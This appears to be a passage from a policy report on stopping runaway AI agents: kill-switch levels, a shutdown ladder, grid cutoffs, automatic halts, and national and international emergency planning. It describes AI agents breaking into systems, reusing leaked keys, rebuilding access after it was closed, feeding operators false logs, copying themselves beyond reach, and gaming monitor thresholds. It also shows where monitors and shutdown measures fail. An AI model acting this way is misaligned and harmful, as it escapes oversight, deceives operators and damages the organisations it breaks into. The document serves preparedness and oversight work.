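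Congress could also require the government to publish its reasons for a shutdown once the danger had passed. Lieu's bill provides for a report to Congress, but it exempts from freedom of information laws the non-public information that companies submit. Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers, but without at least a summary, the public couldn't tell whether officials were using the power against rogue agents or against companies the president disliked.

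A time limit on a shutdown order would need an exception for cases where the company couldn't account for every copy of the system. OpenAI shut down the last known version of its research model ten days after it began stopping the July tests, so a non-renewable 72-hour order would have expired a week before that.

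## How a shutdown would be carried out

A shutdown order goes to a company, and someone then has to find the AI system and switch it off. If the system runs under one account in one company's data center, that might take minutes. If it has spread to other people's machines, no single company can switch it off. Scribner notes that a powerful system runs across many computers, so unplugging one of them would not stop it.

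### From one account to a data center

Feldgoise and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort kill switches by the level at which they work, from software and network connections down to chips and buildings. Each level's owner is whoever is technically able to carry out a shutdown order, which may not be the developer. An action at any level can be narrow or broad. The table applies this approach to five levels.

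| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | What else the broad action disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer, or the business using the agent | Halt one request or agent | Suspend a company's whole account | The company's harmless agents |
| Model | The developer, or a cloud provider hosting it | Disable one capability | Withdraw the model | Every product built on it |
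| Network | Internet providers and data center operators | Block one address | Disconnect a whole site | The site's other customers |
| Chip | The cloud provider or data center operator | Switch off one chip | Switch off all the chips of one type | Other work on the same chips |
| Data center | The operator, or the electricity company | Cut power to one row of machines | Cut power to the building | Everything in the building |

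MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works at the account level. According to Scribner, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This control is very precise, but an operator can only block credentials that someone knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left behind keys that other agents later found and used.

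Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June is the best evidence of how quickly a developer can shut down individual models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Fortune (2026) reported that the company cut off access late that day, so the shutdown took less than seven hours. Anthropic's other models kept running. But nobody was resisting, the models ran where Anthropic could reach them, and the company knew which ones to stop.

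In a real emergency, responders may first have to work out how to carry out the shutdown. Feldgoise and colleagues want them to establish where the incident is coming from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Stopping a criminal who is using a commercial model might only require blocking an address or account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, and more people to coordinate them.

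Controls built into chips could make a shutdown less dependent on finding the right person. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a signal that each chip must receive every minute to keep working. A system that cut itself off from the outside world would stop within a minute, but a computer failure at the authority sending the signal would also stop the AI in every hospital that relied on these chips.

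Castro (2024) objects in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that such controls would raise costs for American chipmakers and make foreign customers fear that Washington could turn off their computers. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* adds that the switch would attract hackers. The proposal would also need years to take effect, because companies would keep using the chips they already own.

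### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the end.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
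| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the site's landlord | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
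| 6. Cut grid power | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The paper illustrates the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. Nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials. The model's developer can't help, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

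That deals with the first three steps, but not the fourth. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." The operator of the rented machines could do this as soon as someone persuaded it to. Colgan and colleagues accept that a court order could overcome an operator's refusal, though it would take time. Their case for the last two steps therefore depends on an operator that can't or won't act. They argue that this is more likely than it sounds, because a capable system could try to deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise shut it down.

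None of this happened in July, when OpenAI ended the test runs itself at the third step. The first step delayed the company, and an official with authority over the country's entire power grid could not have made up for that delay.

Responders don't have to try the steps one at a time. If each of the first five took two hours and failed, they would reach the sixth after ten hours. By then, harm that doubled every 12 hours would not quite have doubled, but harm that doubled every hour would have grown about a thousandfold. For the faster failure, it would make sense to telephone the developer, the cloud provider and the data center at the same time, even if that caused some unnecessary disruption.

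### Why cutting the electricity is a weak last resort

Data centers automatically protect themselves against losing grid power. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. According to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, batteries at nearby data centers took over instantly. At many sites, equipment counted the dips and, after about three in a minute, moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, and about 1,260 of those stayed off for hours.

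If an official cut the grid power to a rogue AI system, a data center with its own generators would probably keep the system running, at least until the fuel ran out. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of data centers in Virginia switched to their own generators after a line failed, according to PJM, the regional grid operator.

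Some data centers barely need the grid. *Data Center Private Power* (Farney, 2026) describes operators building their own power plants. According to a magazine report in the AI Incident Database, Elon Musk's xAI installed as many as 35 gas turbines to get its Colossus data center running quickly. Stopping a site like that would mean cutting off its gas as well as its grid power, or sending someone inside.

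A sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid, because power stations briefly produce more electricity than customers use. This is probably a minor objection to shutting down one site. In the Virginia event, PJM lost nearly 4% of its total demand without warning and rebalanced the system within nine minutes. Disconnecting dozens of large sites at once would be riskier, though grid operators could prepare if they were warned.

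The law is a bigger obstacle. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American electricity rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting a customer whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but by then the AI agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

Existing emergency powers over electricity are meant to keep power flowing to other customers, not to shut down computers. *The President and the Power Grid* describes section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, under which the Department of Energy can order the temporary connection of power plants and transmission lines in a war or emergency. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an order in October 2026 let a distributor direct large customers to use backup power.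 A Texas law lets officials cut power to data centers when the grid is under strain, according to The Spokesman-Review. A data center can relieve the grid by switching to its own generators and keep its computers running.

Colgan and colleagues think people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. They are more worried about a moderately dangerous system running on machines that everyone can identify, because officials would probably hesitate to break the law to shut it down.

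### Copies beyond the reach of a switch

A system could survive a shutdown by running somewhere else, keeping access nobody knows about, hiding its activity or persuading people not to act. Running somewhere else is the hardest to counter because it weakens every method in the table. Colgan and colleagues say that shutting a system down is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

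A simple calculation shows how thorough the responders would have to be. Suppose they shut down a share f of all the copies every t hours, and the number of surviving copies doubles every d hours. The total falls only if

f > 1 − 2^(−t/d)

If responders complete a round every 24 hours, they must find more than 75% of the copies each time to reduce their number when the copies double every 12 hours, and almost 94% when they double every six. Finding half of them every 12 hours would not be enough in either case. Nobody has measured a doubling time for self-copying frontier models, which need specialised computers to run. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so copies could run in more places than could have trained the model, and those places are smaller and harder to detect.

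When a model's weights are open, people already have copies before anything goes wrong, and the developer can't recall them. Officials would have to reach every operator separately, including those abroad and those who never told anyone they had a copy. Vermeer calls a global cutoff "an almost impossible thing to do".

Some failures of open-weight models could still be stopped. A model file does nothing until someone runs it, and a business whose agent goes wrong can switch off its own machine. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. Open weights matter most when the same fault appears in many places or when a system is actively spreading. They can also help defenders in an emergency, because nobody can take the models away from them. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack.

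### What stops along with the system

A broader shutdown stops more harmless work along with the dangerous system. Anthropic's customers had no warning in June, but they could still use its weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8. That helped businesses that used the new models to draft letters, but not those that had bought them for work the older models couldn't do. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, treats the episode as a warning to businesses about continuity planning. Shutting down a whole data center would also have stopped the older models running there, along with unrelated services.

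In a hospital, the effect of a shutdown would depend on what the model did. If it wrote notes, staff could type their own for a day. If it chose which scans doctors read first, the hospital would need another way to find the urgent ones, and enough people to do it. Many hospitals could face such problems on the same day, as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. If the agent has charged a customer but not yet placed the order, someone has to notice that the order is missing. An agent that controls equipment may need to put it in a safe state before stopping. For this reason, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, quoted by Hall, describes a kill switch as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system.

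These costs also make people slower to act. Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch, even one that is easy to build, because a shutdown costs them money and customers. A good fallback reduces that reluctance. In the earlier example of a $1 billion shutdown, a working alternative for customers might cut the cost to $200 million. Officials could then justify the order with a 0.2% chance of real danger instead of 1%, which would let them act on much weaker evidence.

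TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some customers already ask for powers like a kill switch in their contracts with AI suppliers. A hospital with such a power could stop its own agents, so it would be less likely to need the developer to shut down every customer's agents.

### Automatic halts and the lesson from stock markets

An automatic halt shortens the response time because nobody has to decide in the moment whether to stop the system. Someone sets a limit in advance, and the system pauses whenever it crosses that limit, whether or not anyone understands why. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause was enough to steady the price of one contract.

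American stock exchanges also have a rule that stops trading across the entire market when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below its previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Regulators introduced the first version of the rule after the crash of October 1987, and the present limits date from 2013.

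Nothing triggered the US stock market's circuit breakers for seven years. Then, as COVID-19 spread in March 2020, the market fell 7% on four out of eight trading days, and the breakers paused trading each time.

| Date in March 2020 | When trading stopped | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

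On three of the four days, prices closed lower than when the halt began, so the halts did not end the selling. But the market never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and helped calm trading. The group could not observe the same days without halts, and its members had helped run the system they were judging.

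China's experience with automatic trading halts was much worse. From 1 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

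The usual explanation is the magnet effect. As prices approach a limit, investors hurry to sell before trading halts, and their selling pushes prices to the limit. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to sell at once. But the Chinese rule wasn't the only cause of the selling, since the index fell by about 5% on 11 January, when the rule was no longer in force.

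An automatic rule might pause AI agents when they use too many new credentials, contact too many unfamiliar computers or spend too much money within an hour. OpenAI has said its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Scribner. Its present 30-minute rule only partly meets that goal, because staff still decide whether to shut a system down.

Defining the limit is harder for AI agents than for a stock market. A share index is a single public number calculated by an agreed method, and a 7% fall is itself the harm that the rule is meant to slow. No single number measures how dangerous a group of agents has become. A thousand new connections in an hour could be an attack or a busy day at a travel agency. Each company can also see only its own agents.

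A halt that instead depended on a monitor recognising bad behaviour would be only as reliable as the monitor. Scribner reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring in which 40 simulated attacks each ran ten times. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Agents might also adapt to a limit, as investors did in China, for example by contacting 99 computers an hour if they knew the limit was 100.

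After a mistaken 15-minute halt in trading, investors still own the same shares, but a hospital whose AI agents are halted for that long may miss something urgent. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests mechanical breakers that would automatically cut power to the internet, and so to AI, in an emergency. The breakers would not be connected to the internet, so an AI system would have difficulty tampering with them. But using them would also cut off hospitals and emergency services, even in a false alarm, and in a real emergency responders would lose their usual means of talking to each other.

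Automatic halts are easier to justify inside an AI company's own tests, where a pause does little harm and engineers know what the agents are supposed to be doing. A rule that paused OpenAI's July test as soon as ten agents wrote to the same message board would have halted the test on 8 July, the day before the first recorded action against Hugging Face. That limit is easy to choose in hindsight, but before July the company would have had to guess that it should count agents writing to a shared message board.

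## Emergency planning and international response

An automatic halt can stop one company's agents without people having to coordinate. Once a failure has reached several organisations, people have to work together, and every question they haven't settled in advance slows the response. In July 2026, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in three days before the two companies discovered that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

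### What to settle beforehand

Before an emergency, a government needs to decide who will take charge and who will fill in at night or when that person is away. Someone has to keep a current list of the engineers at AI developers and cloud providers who can stop a system, and the officials and engineers need to practise together. Hospitals, banks and power companies also need a way to keep operating while the system is off.

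RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 of them played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second round, a rival model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and open weights, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

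The officials in the exercise spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They had no independent way to judge the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. National agencies had never assessed how exposed power stations and government systems were to such attacks, so the officials couldn't decide what to protect first. Talks with other countries went too slowly to help during the crisis.

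Three sessions about criminal misuse can't show how long a real cabinet would take to respond to a runaway agent. But most of these delays had little to do with the criminals, so an agreed threshold for declaring a crisis and a survey of vulnerable systems would save time whatever had gone wrong.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes a participant in a crisis simulation who said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that one could cover them all. This is a fair objection to a detailed script, but a list of telephone numbers is useful in almost any emergency.

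A year before the European exercises, Somani and colleagues identified gaps in preparation for loss of control. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that this work applied established ideas about emergency preparedness to AI, mainly with Western institutions in mind. The table lists the gaps alongside the July incident, which came almost a year after Somani and colleagues identified them.

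| Stage | Gap RAND found in 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No agreement on the best warning signs, and few outside checks on developers' own tests and monitoring | OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents' written reasoning |
| Escalation | Companies' safety frameworks take different approaches, with no clear threshold for an emergency | Staff traced an alert on 27 June but let the test continue |
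| Containment | Firewalls and similar tools may not be enough, especially if a system gains resources before anyone notices | Agents rebuilt their access when Hugging Face closed one route at a time |

The July incident closely resembles what RAND describes, but OpenAI could still switch its agents off, so the incident didn't test RAND's concern about systems that nobody can contain. RAND wants developers to write down how staff should escalate an alarm within the company and to rehearse the process regularly. A rehearsal takes little effort, and OpenAI might have discovered through one that its on-call staff didn't know when to stop a test.

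### Response and resilience

Gruetzemacher divides the work into response, which stops a failure in progress, and resilience, which people build beforehand. Response means containing the system, removing the threat, and only then lifting the restrictions. Resilience is meant to keep containment possible however capable AI becomes, and to limit the damage that containment itself does.

Emergency measures to stop an AI failure could themselves do enormous damage. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of measures would shut down at most one data center. The next would restrict networks and computing more widely, and the most extreme would shut down power and industrial production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He suggests that officials consider a drastic measure once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure would do.

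Under that rule, preparation shortens the response time. Let C1 be the damage a shutdown would do without preparation, C2 the damage with it, and d the time in which the harm from the incident doubles. Officials could then act earlier by

d × log2(C1 / C2)

Suppose a country would cut off its networks once the harm from an AI failure equaled the damage from disconnecting, and better backups would reduce that damage from $10 billion to $1.25 billion. The country would then disconnect 36 hours sooner if the harm doubles every 12 hours, but only three hours sooner if it doubles every hour. Following this rule also means waiting for damage to occur, which makes it a poor guide when the harm would be permanent.

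For a power grid, Gruetzemacher wants people to be able to shut down generation and distribution with physical controls that software cannot override. Restarting would require two people to prove their identity in person. Systems would then run in a restricted "safe mode" until engineers confirmed the threat was gone. The grid would also need spare capacity and operators who could run it without the AI. A cold country might need a separate plan for gas, since losing the supply in midwinter would be especially dangerous.

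Hospitals need electricity and medicines from outside, and Gruetzemacher lists both among the priorities for further work. The CrowdStrike outage kept some services down for more than 48 hours, which gives a rough idea of how long a hospital might have to manage alone. A sensible target would therefore be at least two days of work without AI, with printed medication lists, a stock of essential drugs and enough doctors who still regularly read scans unaided. Hospitals that shared an AI supplier couldn't count on borrowing one another's staff, because a failure would leave them all needing extra people at the same time.

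Food may be the easiest place to start building resilience. Researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. He also argues that resilience could deter a hostile AI system by making it less sure that an attempt to take control would succeed. This argument is much more speculative than the case for backups, because it depends on the system weighing its chances and preferring to wait.

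### Why sceptics can support resilience

People who doubt that AI failures will escalate can still want backups, because storms, criminals and ordinary software faults also cause outages. Suppose a hospital could save $5 million in each major outage by spending $400,000 a year on a backup. If causes other than AI create a 10% chance of such an outage each year, the backup is worth $500,000 a year to someone who expects no outages from AI. Someone who thinks AI adds two percentage points would value it at $600,000. Both would buy it at $400,000, and they would disagree only if it cost between $500,000 and $600,000.

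Resilience measures also give officials no new power over developers and don't delay product releases. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most restrictions on AI models but want governments to strengthen society's defences. People who want the United States to develop AI quickly have reasons to agree. CNAS (2025), the think tank that proposed chips with operating licences, argued that an innovation-first policy still requires preparation, and that uncertainty about the dangers makes a fast response more important. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as part of a country's strategy for competing in AI, because damaging incidents may become persistent in an economy full of AI agents.

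Resilience can't replace the ability to stop an AI system. A hospital with good backups loses less during each hour of an outage, but the agent that caused it may still be breaking into other hospitals. Backups also don't help people whose private records an agent has already published.

### China's emergency system

China's government has begun to fit AI into its national system for handling emergencies of every kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. A national plan released in February 2025 listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of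 severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

Zhang and colleagues think China's system still does too little to prevent catastrophes. A company must register a generative AI service and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public, but the assessment mainly covers issues such as content, discrimination and commercial fairness. They propose adding tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. Developers would also have to define several capability thresholds beyond their current model's level and say in advance what safeguards each would require. Western safety frameworks already use this if-then approach, and the proposal would make it part of China's registration process.

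One argument for binding rules is that voluntary promises have failed in both China and the West. None of the three Chinese companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

Thresholds could save time in an emergency, because a company that crossed one would already know what to do. They would help less with a danger that nobody had thought to test for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that thresholds mainly serve the first two phases. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Like the registration process, the proposal could fail to cover tests inside a company, such as OpenAI's in July.

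China's response to OpenClaw suggests that its officials can act without waiting for a new law. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. The national cybersecurity response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. But this was a precaution against a known product, and stopping a failure already under way would be harder.

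### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the preparations of 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public documents available by 31 August 2026, then used the answers to rate it on 22 subjects. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are D, C, B, A and S. The table gives the share of countries rated A or S on the subjects most relevant to an emergency.

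| Subject | Share rated A or S |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and learning from them | About 40% |
| Sharing information across borders and holding joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |

Many more countries can identify a general danger than have a good system for receiving reports of specific incidents. A government could publish excellent risk reports and still first learn about a break-in from the news.

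A high rating for incident response requires an emergency plan that covers AI. An A also requires an exercise or experience of a real incident, along with evidence of coordination, recovery or a later review. A country can therefore earn an A without holding an exercise, and even an S doesn't require one, so the 40% figure doesn't show how many countries have held one.

Other evidence identifies a few of these countries. China's national plan covers AI, and officials from Germany, France and the Netherlands have taken part in RAND's exercises, though the Netherlands isn't among the 24. The comparison deliberately gives no overall ranking. If researchers found no public evidence of an arrangement, they recorded a "no", so a country with a secret emergency plan could look unprepared. The comparison rates China and was written by researchers at Chinese institutions, but they published their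 criteria for anyone to check.

None of the ratings measures how quickly governments can respond. A more useful test would be to call each government's emergency contact on a Sunday night, describe a dangerous AI agent, and time how long it takes to reach someone who could stop the agent.

### When to alert other countries

If an AI failure crosses a border, the country that notices it may need another country to stop it. Gomez and colleagues designed their escalation criteria for this situation. They call for joint international action when harm is severe and containing it requires more than one country. For a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere, they suggest a lesser alert to share information or offer help. A few events, such as a developer's loss of control of an AI system, always require escalation, and for these they call for joint action before anyone has confirmed harm.

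Public health rules require countries to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads. A similar rule for AI would save the days that officials might otherwise spend measuring the damage from an incident before reporting it.

Such a rule could have warned Australia sooner about the June breach of its Medicare portal, which its government learned of only in September. If OpenAI had treated the breach as a loss of control as soon as it knew, an immediate alert would have let Australia start checking its systems then. The rule would not have shortened any delay before OpenAI noticed the breach.

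A test based on borders is less helpful for services that people use everywhere, because almost any fault in a popular chatbot affects several countries and officials could receive alerts constantly. Legal wording can also cause delay. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado therefore recommend choosing measurable substitutes for it beforehand and checking who would have the data. For example, a rule could require an alert when an agent has entered computers in two countries without permission.

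Someone also has to receive the alert. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, suggests giving this kind of role to the government institutes that already test AI models together. They have technical staff and working relationships with developers. Allied countries could form joint rapid-response teams from these institutes, as countries do for disease outbreaks. This could speed up both detection and decisions, but only if the institutes had staff on call around the clock and could reach a minister with the power to act. Teams limited to allies would also leave out China, whose developers make the leading open-weight models.

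### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House argues that governments should have draft agreements ready before a crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft had existed for years, so countries could move quickly once the politics changed. For an AI agreement, governments would need to settle the main duties and wording early, with separate parts they could choose between depending on the crisis. The agreement should use existing bodies for enforcement where possible.

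The example is encouraging for treaty drafting but less so for emergencies, because a treaty on gases can wait years for political support, while a failure that doubles every few hours needs a response before leaders could hold a summit. Chatham House accepts that large international meetings are too slow for an emergency. It recommends direct lines between leaders, like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and national emergency powers that take effect automatically under agreed conditions, with limits enforced by courts. These measures would speed up a response more than a draft treaty would. The treaty would be most useful in the following weeks, when governments had to decide whether to let the system run again.

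The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) connects agreed limits on AI, often called red lines, with the monitoring needed to enforce them. For instance, a red line against AI systems copying themselves without permission speeds up a response only if someone is watching for copies and knows whom to tell.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

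Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

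The promise to share alerts could shorten detection, which was the slowest part of the response in July. But the Paris Call sets no deadline, so a company could wait a month and still claim to have kept its word. It also sets no common limits on risk, which leaves signers to argue about what counts as serious. The American government's absence matters more for execution than for warnings. American companies can send warnings directly, but Washington has the most legal power over those companies if one refuses to stop a system.

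Britain hopes to bring in more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, the main countries missing from the Paris Call, so an agreement there could cover them, though their rivalry will make it harder to reach.

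The part of the proposed compact on disclosure is the most likely to save time, if it sets a deadline and names an office in each country to receive reports. Human oversight would help only if the people overseeing a system could also stop it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Some preparation can begin before the compact or a British law is in place. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which could decide within weeks who would lead Britain's response to a runaway system and begin rehearsing that response.
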